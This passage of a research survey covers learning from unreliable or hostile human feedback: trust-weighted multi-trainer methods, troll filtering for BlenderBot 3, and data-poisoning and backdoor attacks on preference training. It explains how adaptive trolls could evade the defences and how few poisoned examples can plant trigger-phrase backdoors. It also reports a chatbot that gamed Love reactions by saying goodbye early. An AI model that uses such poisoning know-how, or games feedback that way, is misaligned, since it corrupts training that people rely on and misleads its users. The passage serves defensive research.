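Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended policy shaping to several trainers and estimated C for each. If a move is the best one, its "right" labels are correct, and otherwise its "wrong" labels are. The learner doesn't know which case it is in, so it uses its own experience of the game to estimate the probability P that the move is the best. The new estimate of C is

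(P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / total number of labels

Suppose a trainer has labelled a move "right" twice and "wrong" eight times, while the learner's experience gives the move a 90% chance of being the best. The first estimate of C is (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) / 10 = 0.26. The learner reinterprets the labels using this estimate, which raises the probability that the move is the best, and then repeats the calculation. C soon settles near 0.2, which means the trainer is usually wrong, so the learner can reverse her labels.

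In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the learner's estimates of each trainer's consistency converged to the true values. The learner did better than one without trainers and better than one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. When there was only one trainer, a trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, as the earlier information formula predicts.

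The learner can do this because the game's points show whether a trainer's labels are right or reversed. A robot that learns its whole objective from people has no such points. Yamagata and colleagues' result therefore applies to tasks that already have a correct score, where feedback only speeds up learning.

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, tried to do without a score by judging trainers against one another. Each trainer x has a trust value

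P(x) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

where a is the evidence for her and b the evidence against her. Everyone therefore starts at one half. At first the learner relies mostly on a vote weighted by trust. As evidence accumulates, it shifts to a Bayesian calculation that treats P(x) as the probability that x is right. After each decision, trainers who agreed with it gain evidence in their favour, and the others gain evidence against them. The amount is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, so close decisions count for less.

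Suppose three trainers judge the first move, and two call it good. The vote is 2/3 for "good" and 1/3 for "bad", so each trainer's evidence changes by 1/3. Trust in the two rises to 0.57, and trust in the third falls to 0.43. If the two are lying, the learner has made its first mistake and given them more influence over the next decision. Guo and colleagues rule this out by assuming that more than half the trainers are better than chance.

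In a test with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, combining voting with the Bayesian calculation was almost always more accurate than using either alone. Plain voting was slightly better only when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. In a grid-world task with five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the learner came about 90% of the way to the best policy, compared with about 70% with a single trainer. It also queried the trainers again about moves where its confidence was low. Average reliability was above one half in every test, so these results don't show what happens when most trainers are hostile.

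### Judging each answer on its own

Methods for preference comparisons often assess answers only by their plausibility, regardless of who gave them. The best-known example is *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. Early in training, an answer to which the reward model assigns a low probability is therefore more likely to be false.

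Let p be the probability that the current reward model gives to the supervisor's answer. RIME keeps the answer for training if

−ln p < −ln ρ + ρ/2 + βs

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers trusted at the last update, where an answer's loss is −ln p. If every honest answer has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives it a probability of at least e^−ρ. The opposite answer then has a probability of at most 1 − e^−ρ, so its loss is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2, which gives the first two terms. The last term adds tolerance, because the robot keeps producing new kinds of behaviour that the model hasn't learned to judge. This term is the spread of the losses, s, multiplied by a factor β that falls from 3 to 1 during training.

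With ρ at 0.5 and s at 0.3, for example, RIME at first keeps any answer with a probability above 16%, and later only those above 29%. It reverses any answer with a probability below 0.1% and drops the rest.

RIME first trains the reward model to predict how novel each situation is, so that it doesn't start filtering answers with a random model. Novelty isn't the true reward, but learning to predict it gives the model a better starting point than random values.

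Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks with error rates of up to 30%. Averaged over the error rates, the success rate for pressing a button with a simulated arm was 86% with RIME and 50% with PEBBLE. For sweeping an object into a hole, it was 52% with RIME and 19% with PEBBLE. The two methods tied on a running task. RIME still needed many more answers as the error rate rose. With 10,000 answers, success on the button task was 99.9% at 10% errors but 39% at 30% errors. Reaching 80% success at the higher error rate took 20,000 answers.

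In another RIME experiment, five students with no robotics training compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, about four times the error rate of B-Pref's Mistake teacher. With RIME, the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of the students' answers. The students were trying to help, and some of the disagreements may have been differences in taste about backflips.

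MCP, short for "mixing corrupted preferences", blends answers instead of dropping them. Hosseini and colleagues, who used it for comparison, describe it as augmenting the data to reduce the effect of false labels. In the usual form of such blending, a new training example made from 70% of one comparison and 30% of another gets the same mixture of their labels. If the first label is 1 and the second is 0, the new label is 0.7, which reduces the pressure on the model to fit either answer exactly. This weakens the effect of a false answer, but the answer still pushes the model in the wrong direction.

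Neither method makes good use of a supervisor who reverses everything. Suppose four supervisors answer 100 questions each, and one of them reverses all her answers. A perfect filter would leave 300 true answers, while a designer who knew about the reversal could flip hers back and have 400. RIME's rule for reversing answers recovers little of this, because it applies only when the model already gives the opposite answer a probability above 99.9% and so has almost nothing left to learn from it. The rule did seem to help in one test, raising success on the button task from 51% to 80% when 30% of answers were wrong, but those figures average only five runs with widely varying results.

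Filtering also depends on errors being harder to fit than honest answers. Random flips are harder to fit, but a supervisor who lies only about wet mugs produces a simple pattern that a network can learn. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested errors that depend on features of the behaviour, and found that in some cases they made a leading noise-robust method perform much worse. A filter can also drop an honest answer because the answer corrects a mistake in the model.

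Other recent methods reduce this dependence on the model's own judgement. *TREND* (2025) adds demonstrations, which provide evidence besides the disputed answers. Xie and colleagues use each answer to rule out some reward functions, but cautiously enough that the method tolerates false answers without identifying them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models and combines them differently for different behaviours, so conflicting answers don't have to fit a single model. But these models don't correspond to particular people, so the designer can't use them to identify who is lying.

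### A signed trust value for each supervisor

Hosseini and colleagues did use the identity of each supervisor. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, adds the signed trust parameters described earlier to PEBBLE and learns them at the same time as the reward.

After each comparison, trust changes in proportion to

(answer − predicted probability) × reward difference

The answer is 1 if she picked the first clip and 0 if she picked the second. Suppose the reward model rates the first clip 2 points higher and her trust is 1, so the predicted probability that she picks the first clip is 0.88. If she does, her trust rises in proportion to 0.12 × 2 = 0.24. If she picks the second, it falls in proportion to 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. If someone answers by tossing a coin, her trust falls on average until it reaches zero, where the average change is zero. If someone reverses her answers, her trust keeps falling and becomes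 negative, so her answers count in reverse.

The raw trust values can grow without limit, so the method squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1 and divides them by the largest in absolute size. It also gives each supervisor a weight w proportional to the size of her trust. Her influence on the reward therefore depends on the square of her trust, and someone with a tenth of the highest trust has only a hundredth of the influence. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

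reward loss = w × ℓ(trust, held fixed × reward difference)

trust loss = ℓ(trust × reward difference, held fixed)

where ℓ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The first changes only the reward model and the second changes only the trust values. Without this separation, training could reduce the reward loss just by changing the weights, whether or not that made the trust values more accurate.

The right ranking and its reverse fit the answers equally well, so the method still needs a way to choose between them. It starts the reward model at zero for every clip and gives every supervisor the same trust value. Because the rewards don't differ yet, the first update changes only the reward model and weights all supervisors equally. If reliable supervisors outnumber those who reverse their answers, this update moves the reward model toward the right ranking. The trust values then separate, which reinforces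 the first update.

### When signed trust finds the right ranking

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without a robot. They generated 500 artificial trajectories with known rewards and had each simulated supervisor compare 256 pairs that no other supervisor saw. They tried two starting points, zero and large random rewards. The table shows how often the learner found the right ranking in 200 runs.

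| Supervisors | Random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversing | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversing | 62.5% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the random start's failures to its arbitrary direction, which the trust values then reinforce. That alone would suggest a success rate of about 50%, so something else must also have worked against the reliable majority. However, the start didn't have to be exactly zero. With starting differences as large as an ordinary neural network's, the success rate with a reliable majority was still at least 92%.

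They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversing supervisors in a group of ten. With the zero start, the learner found the right ranking in about 99% of runs when reliable supervisors outnumbered reversing ones. It did about as well as chance when the two numbers were equal, and it learned the reversed ranking when there were more reversing supervisors. Random supervisors made little difference except near a tie. Reliable supervisors therefore don't need to be a majority of the group, as long as they outnumber the reversing ones.

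Part-time adversaries were harder to exploit. With three reliable supervisors and one part-time adversary, the learner found the right ranking in every run. But a supervisor who reversed half of her answers ended up with trust near zero, and one who reversed a quarter kept slightly positive trust. The learner has only one trust value per person, so it can't represent that someone is honest about some questions and lies about others. An annotator who lies only when a rare trigger phrase appears would probably keep nearly full trust, and her few lies would count as much as her honest answers.

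### Results on control tasks

The control experiments used four simulated tasks, but the comparisons with PEBBLE, RIME and MCP covered only three. Four supervisors each judged their own pairs of clips, and one reversed her answers. On the sweeping task, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, against 100% for a learner with access to the true reward. RIME's success rate was about half of TriTrust's, and those of PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On a running task, TriTrust's return was about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best of the others. TriTrust also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

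When the fourth supervisor answered at random instead, all the methods learned the sweeping task and the differences between them were smaller. TriTrust still had the best final result, though it learned more slowly than RIME at first. The smaller differences fit the idea that TriTrust's main advantage comes from reversing answers, since random answers contain no information that reversing could recover.

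The fourth task, walking, tested that idea more directly. With two reliable supervisors and three random ones, TriTrust earned 263 after 500 comparisons. When a reversing supervisor replaced one of the random ones, it earned 533. The same replacement helped in three of the four mixtures where the researchers could compare the two, and the average gain at 500 comparisons was 98. The gain disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, when the learner had enough honest answers anyway. More answers brought no such improvement when reversing supervisors dominated.

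These comparisons overstate how much better TriTrust is than filtering in general. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were designed for individual false answers, not for a person who reverses all of them. Neither method uses the supervisors' identities. A fairer comparison is with a method in the style of Dawid and Skene, which estimates each supervisor's probability of answering correctly and can therefore reverse answers too. On the walking task with two reliable, two random and one reversing supervisor, this method levelled off at a return of about 850 and later fell to 700, while TriTrust stayed at around 950. TriTrust without the weights w reached about 550. Much of the advantage over RIME may therefore come from knowing who gave each answer, but the researchers didn't run RIME on this task.

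The simulated adversaries were also about as easy to detect as a hostile supervisor can be. They reversed their answers from beginning to end and never reacted to what the learner did. A person who understood the method could answer honestly until the learner's trust in her was high and then start to lie, and her first lies would have full weight. She could also concentrate her lies in the first few comparisons, which largely determine whether the learner finds the right ranking or its reverse. Someone with four accounts could outvote three honest supervisors, and the learner would then reverse the honest answers. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using evidence from outside the crowd to determine the direction of the reward, as the points from the game did for Yamagata and colleagues, but they haven't yet built this into the method.

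## Chatbots that learn from helpful users and trolls

In the robot simulations, the experimenters chose the clips, and each supervisor judged hundreds of them. Users of a public chatbot may give only a few answers each, and also write many of the messages it learns from, so a hostile user can choose both the question and the false answer. Meta faced this problem when it released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, because it planned to train later versions on their conversations and feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests ways to learn from well-meaning users ("helpers") while ignoring the rest ("trolls").

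### The SafetyMix benchmark

In the SafetyMix benchmark, a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users. The messages are real. Paid workers wrote 30,000 of them for an earlier study, half in ordinary language and half to fool a classifier. An unsafe message of the second kind might be an insult without swear words.

Each run used 200 training messages, about ten per user, and another 24 for deciding when to stop training. The researchers kept these numbers small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They tested the classifier on 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages with correct labels. The error rate gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so a classifier that labels every message safe scores 50%.

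Helpers post ordinary messages and label them correctly. In most experiments, half the users were trolls of one of these types:

- Standard trolls post ordinary messages and flip 80% of the labels.
- Master trolls flip 80% of the labels on disguised messages.
- Lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, so about 40% of their labels are wrong.
- Safe trolls mark everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe.
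- Gaslight trolls post only disguised unsafe messages and mark them all safe.

### Judging messages, users or both

The simplest defence judges each message separately, by cross-validation:

1. Divide the training messages into groups.
2. For each group, train a classifier on the other groups and use it to predict the labels in this one.
3. Remove every message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
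4. Train the final classifier on the remaining messages.

Each prediction comes from a classifier that never saw the label in question, so it can't simply have memorised a troll's answer.

Per-user removal uses the same predictions, but calculates how often each user disagrees with them. It removes all messages from any user whose disagreement rate exceeds a threshold. The combined method first removes the worst users, then removes individual messages from the others.

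Ju and colleagues also tried a soft score, which never rejects a user outright:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × (average f of the user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability that the cross-validation classifier gives to the user's label, and α sets how much the message counts relative to the user's record. Messages that score below a threshold are removed. Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and the classifier gives a label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the message stays. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the message is removed.

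The table gives the final classifier's error rates in per cent. Perfect removal uses the researchers' own knowledge of who the trolls were.

| Method | No trolls | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 31 | 29 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Answer-level removal | 5 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 31 |
| Per-user removal | 6 | 23 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 21 | 38 |
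| Combined removal | 5 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Soft score | 4 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

With standard trolls, ordinary training had an error rate of 31%, up from 4% with helpers only. The combined method reduced this to 12%. Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8%, because the classifier had fewer messages to learn from. When there were no trolls, the combined method raised the error rate by only one percentage point.

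Ju and colleagues conclude that a defence should use each user's whole record. But removing whole users wasn't enough on its own, and it did worse than answer-level removal against standard trolls. The researchers think per-user removal is too severe, since most trolls label some messages correctly. Their detection figures don't fit this explanation very well. Against safe trolls, per-user removal found 95% of the false labels, and 48% of the labels it removed were false. The combined method found 96%, but only 40% of the labels it removed were false. It removed more correct labels than per-user removal did, yet had half the error rate. With only 200 messages per run and ten runs per result, some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

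### Why gaslight trolls escape

Every method that removed messages did worse against gaslight trolls than ordinary training did. The combined method had an error rate of 28%, compared with 21% for ordinary training.

Cross-validation detects labels that disagree with the rest of the data, but these trolls' labels agree with one another. Suppose 100 disguised unsafe messages are divided evenly among three groups. The classifier that checks one group has learned from the roughly 67 disguised messages in the other two, all marked safe. Helpers in this setting post only ordinary messages, so nobody labels a disguised one correctly. The classifier therefore predicts "safe", which matches the troll's label.

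The same false labels make honest ones look suspicious. When a helper marks an insult as unsafe, a classifier that has learned to label insults as safe may contradict the helper. Answer-level removal found only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct. If many of those correct labels were honest reports of unsafe messages, removing them would explain why filtering was worse than doing nothing.

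Per-user removal had the highest error rate of all, even though it found 63% of the gaslight trolls' labels and removed no correct ones. One possible cause is that the 24 messages used to decide when to stop training also carry users' labels. If half of them are disguised insults marked safe, a classifier that misses insults will score better on them.

Real users sometimes praise a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found cases of this when they read some of the requests that had led to praise in two large collections of chatbot conversations. A learner that treats praise as approval would take these answers as good examples, whether or not the user meant to corrupt it. Requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. This difference is uncertain because a language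 model picked out the praise, and it was only 55% accurate at sorting messages into praise, complaints and neither on a hand-labelled sample.

### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Ju and colleagues also tried detection on messages real people sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages in the deployment data to be poor, and 42% of those poor messages to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the majority decided each message's rating.

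The users hadn't labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its writer had marked it safe. They used an existing safety classifier, trained on other data, instead of cross-validation. For several values of α, the soft score identified poor messages more accurately than judging each message separately. The paper shows this with precision-recall curves and gives no single figure for the improvement.

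This is evidence that people who write one bad message tend to write others. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same tendency for unsafe messages. But the test didn't involve false feedback, and more than half of the poor messages had some other fault, such as being off topic. The test also avoided the main difficulty with gaslight trolls, because the messages had no influence on the classifier that judged them.

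Users could also give the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The researchers counted a reply as disliked if any of three crowdworkers disliked it, so these figures understate agreement with likes and overstate agreement with dislikes.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, from 227,637 conversations. It classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages, and about a quarter were adversarial. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers approved of 92% of the replies that users had liked and 85% of those without feedback. In adversarial conversations, the liked replies still did slightly better, at 81% to 77%. They should have done worse if most of the hostile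 users had been reversing their ratings, so many people who insult a chatbot apparently still rate it sincerely.

The researchers then applied per-user removal to real feedback. A reward model trained on 94,428 user ratings matched crowdworkers' judgements 80.7% of the time, and removing suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, though it had an advantage because crowdworkers also labelled the test data. The filter made little difference, perhaps because few ratings were hostile. Users and crowdworkers often disagreed for other reasons. Crowdworkers approved of 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

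Crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of replies from the new chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, against 85.3% for its predecessor. Xu and colleagues had discarded positive examples from users who posted unsafe messages, but the remaining labels came from a reward model and a safety classifier that had both learned from crowdworkers. The researchers didn't train a version without the discarding rule, so it is unknown how much the rule contributed to the improvement.

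### Asking several users about the same message

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposed showing each message to several users and inferring the right label from the pattern of their ratings. The idea comes from essay marking, where some examiners are stricter than others. The statistical method, latent class analysis, is related to Dawid and Skene's model and uses only the ratings, not the text.

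Suppose messages 1 to 4 are safe and messages 5 and 6 are unsafe. Users 1 and 2 are trolls, although user 2 accidentally tells the truth about message 3. User 3 is honest.

| Message | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 6 | safe | safe | unsafe |

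A majority vote gets only message 3 right. Latent class analysis instead assumes two groups of messages, A and B, and a fixed chance that each user says "safe" to a message in each group. It first guesses these chances and the size of each group. It then alternates between calculating which group each message probably belongs to and using the result to re-estimate the chances, until the numbers barely change.

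Suppose the current estimate is that two-thirds of messages are in group A, where users 1 and 2 each say "unsafe" 90% of the time and user 3 says "safe" 90% of the time. In group B, all three do the opposite. For message 3, the two possibilities have these weights:

A: 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054

B: 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.003

The probability that message 3 belongs to group A is therefore 0.054 / 0.057, or about 95%. Messages 1, 2 and 4 are even more likely to belong to group A, and messages 5 and 6 form group B.

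The ratings don't show which group is safe. Ilagan assumes the larger group is, because a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. Group A is then safe, and all six labels are correct. The method also keeps the trolls' ratings and in effect reverses them.

The simulations used 200 messages and 50 users, with five random users rating each message. Between 10% and 30% of the messages were unsafe, and helpful users made mistakes 5% of the time. When 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method was highly accurate and always beat a majority vote. When 90% were trolls who answered at random, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

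The difference is mostly in how much information each rating carries. A troll who reverses 95% of labels is right 5% of the time, so each rating carries about 0.7 bits by the earlier formula. A troll who answers at random 95% of the time is right 52.5% of the time, so each rating carries about 0.002 bits. With five helpers among 50 users, about 58% of messages get no rating from a helper.

Ilagan didn't compare the method directly with cross-validation, which would have needed much more computing. The method also requires more work from users. Collecting five ratings for each of 200 messages means 1,000 in total, whereas SafetyMix used one label per message. Users may also not want strangers to check messages from their private conversations.

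### Later methods for user feedback

Chatbot companies can't usually ask several people about the same private conversation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, therefore check users in another way. When ChatGPT shows someone two replies and asks which is better, both normally come from the same model. Cai and Li generate one with a stronger model and one with a weaker model. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's reply is then

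½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often careful people would prefer it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, careful users pick the stronger model 70% of the time and those who click at random do so 50% of the time. Someone at 60% has an attentiveness of 0.5. The company can estimate μ by having its own staff judge a few dozen pairs.

This method needs a fairly long record of each user's votes. Over 20 votes, chance alone typically shifts a random clicker's share of votes for the stronger reply by 11 percentage points, more than half the gap between random and careful users. The model also can't represent hostility, because η can't go below zero. Someone who picks the stronger reply only 30% of the time may be reversing every vote, but the method would treat this person as careless and discard the votes.

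Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do allow negative reliability, using the same signed formula as Hosseini and colleagues. They estimate rewards and reliability together without known answers. Their algorithm centres and rescales the rewards after each round, but this doesn't settle which of the two opposite rankings is right. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that latent class models of judges also need some trusted answers, because agreement can't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

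Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users gave to about one reply in a thousand. Users rarely love a refusal, so the reward model trained on these reactions learned to penalise refusals even when they were appropriate. Filtering the data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so they kept the hostile users' examples and added a separate safety reward model trained on experts' labels.

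In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. People often give a Love reaction to a friendly goodbye, so the model had learned to say goodbye too early. The safety reward couldn't prevent this because needless goodbyes are safe.

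Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a model on replies rewritten in response to users' complaints. Without filtering, this improved the model's win rate in simulated user judgements by 2.5 percentage points. When reward models screened the rewrites first, the win rate rose by 23.4 points. The screening removed low-quality requests and inconsistent complaints as well as harmful feedback, so we can't tell from this result how much of the damage came from trolls.

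### What a troll who knows the method could exploit

None of the simulated trolls adapted to the defence. Someone who understood it could aim at whatever the designer has chosen to trust.

Cross-validation depends on the other users. If the threshold for removing a user is 40% disagreement, a troll with ten messages can lie about three of them and stay. The combined method might still catch those three lies individually, unless they concern a topic on which the classifier has little training data. A group as organised as the one that attacked Tay could supply enough matching lies to form the consensus. Any method that relies on a user's record is weaker against new accounts, which have none yet.

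Latent class analysis can withstand a lying majority, but only if most messages are safe. Trolls who can submit messages as well as rate them could fill a batch with unsafe ones. Once unsafe messages outnumber safe ones, the method swaps the names of the two groups and reverses every label, including those from honest users. Ilagan warns that most messages in a small batch may also be unsafe by chance. The method can't use ratings from anyone who gives every message the same label, and if too many trolls do this, too few users may remain to fit the model. Like TriTrust, the model can't represent a troll who lies about only one subject.

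Cai and Li's method depends on the known difference between two models. A troll could evade it by voting for the better reply most of the time and lying only on a few chosen questions. The rule that discards praise from users who post unsafe messages has a similar weakness, since a troll can write politely and still rate dishonestly.

A safety model trained by experts is harder for users to corrupt, because users' feedback never reaches it. But it protects only the qualities the experts judged, and hostile users can still influence everything else. If the designer retrains the chatbot on new conversations, some of that influence may carry over into the next version's training data. Ju and colleagues didn't test repeated training, and they leave open whether the resulting errors would build up or correct themselves.

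## How much hostile feedback it takes to change a language model

The BlenderBot researchers could count hostile users but couldn't measure how those users' false ratings affected the finished chatbot. Several teams have now measured such effects in language models by planting a known number of false answers in the training data. Their results depend heavily on whether the attacker controls whole training examples or only votes. They also depend on whether the model chooses from options that include the false answer or has to produce it on its own.

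### Attackers who can only prompt and vote

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a hostile user who can only write prompts and vote on the replies. This attacker tried to spread descriptions of animals that don't exist, false financial news, and computer code with a security flaw.

Most of the experiments trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were hostile and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from upvotes and downvotes on individual responses instead of comparisons between responses.

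To find out how much such training could change, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the data. After training, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The attack was weaker when the model wrote the replies and the attacker could only vote on them. The table shows how often the model chose or produced the attacker's content after training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them hostile. The two figures for fictional animals come from two versions of the attack.

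| Content | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animals | 51% and 65%, up from 5% | No visible effect |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No visible effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the model went from usually picking the true answer to picking between the two at about the rate of chance. At 65% and 80.7%, it picked the false answer more often than the true one.

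For the animals and the news, open answers stayed the same even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were hostile. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, 16% of open answers contained the false content. Insecure code was much easier to spread. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model already knows both ways of writing the code, so the votes only have to change which one it favours. The type of question may not explain the whole difference between the two columns, because for the open questions the researchers used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one.

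The training method also mattered. With DPO and the same fictional animals, the figures were 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. The paper calls these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%.

For the false news, the researchers also varied the number of hostile examples, and with 100 among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time. One person could supply that many votes. In separate tests, three models produced the false statement in 43% to 68% of attempts, so collecting 100 upvotes would take roughly 150 to 230 attempts. However, the researchers built the hostile feedback themselves instead of collecting it from real users, and they put it straight into the training set, so it never had to pass a company's filters.

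### Earlier attacks with more control

Earlier studies usually gave the attacker more control. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker add complete comparisons, including the replies, to two public datasets. The attacker aimed to make a model mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The added comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other.

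The researchers first trained the model on the preferred replies, including the planted ones. They then had it write 32 replies to each prompt, picked the one that a corrupted reward model scored highest, and trained the model on those picks. They repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions became more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked replies. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at favourable mentions, the model made them in response to at least 95% of the test prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

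Corrupting the reward model didn't always change the language model. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model preferred the attacker's replies to genuine good ones at least 82.8% of the time. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) similarly found that hostile annotations had to make up about 5% of the data to corrupt the final model, but only about 0.5% to corrupt the reward model.

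The choice of false answers matters as well as their number. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attacker who could only flip existing answers tried to make a model write longer replies. Carefully chosen flips worked much better than random ones.

### Count or share

A percentage measured on one dataset doesn't show how many false answers it would take to corrupt a model trained on a larger one. If 100 false answers corrupt a model trained on 10,000 examples, corrupting a model trained on a million might take 10,000 false answers, or still only 100.

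Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many harmful documents it takes to change a model during pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of general text. They planted documents that taught the model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

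They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many hostile ones the attack needed. Neither experiment involved preferences, and the evidence on preference training comes from the false-news test by Hillel and colleagues, which used one small model and multiple-choice questions.

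Theory seems at first to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest dataset in order to produce a particular target policy. They assumed that rewards are weighted sums of known features. For one-step choices such as single chatbot replies, one of their results for RLHF is that the attacker never needs more than about

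3.6 × (λW² + 2nW)

added comparisons. Here n is the number of honest comparisons, W is the length of the vector of reward weights that would produce the target policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With W and λ at 1 and 10,000 honest comparisons, the formula gives about 72,000.

This number is always enough, but a cleverer attacker might need far fewer. If the honest data already favour the target policy, the attacker needs none. Some later papers treat the result as a minimum, which makes such attacks look harder than anyone has proved them to be.

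Nika and colleagues prove a minimum amount of hostile feedback for DPO, but their formula subtracts n, the number of honest comparisons. If λ is 1 and the target policy's weights are a distance of 10 from the starting policy's, the minimum is 360 − n, ignoring the attacker's margin of error. With 10,000 honest comparisons this is negative, so it rules nothing out. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but argue that an attacker's target will usually be far enough from the starting policy for the minimum to be informative.

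*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only flip existing preference labels in the dataset. Like Trim-K, which the same researchers proposed, it uses the fact that, for log-linear policies, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to the right total.

In their tests, flipping seven of 50 comparisons of Reddit replies, or ten of 401, was enough to reach the attacker's target policy. On the set of 50, both of their algorithms found exactly the right seven. The trained policy ended up about 19 times as far from the honest policy as from the target. But the researchers chose the flips first and then defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find a small set of flips if one exists, not that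 a few flips can produce any policy the attacker wants.

Yang and colleagues also prove a minimum for flips:

number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

G is the length of the gradient that the honest data would produce at the target policy, which measures how strongly training on that data would move the model away from the target. β is the DPO parameter that scales the implied scores. The gradient is a sum over all the comparisons, so making the dataset ten times as large with the same mix of subjects makes both G and the minimum number of flips about ten times as large. Even under this theory, then, the share of false answers matters when the honest data would move the model away from the target.

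### When honest data dilute the attack

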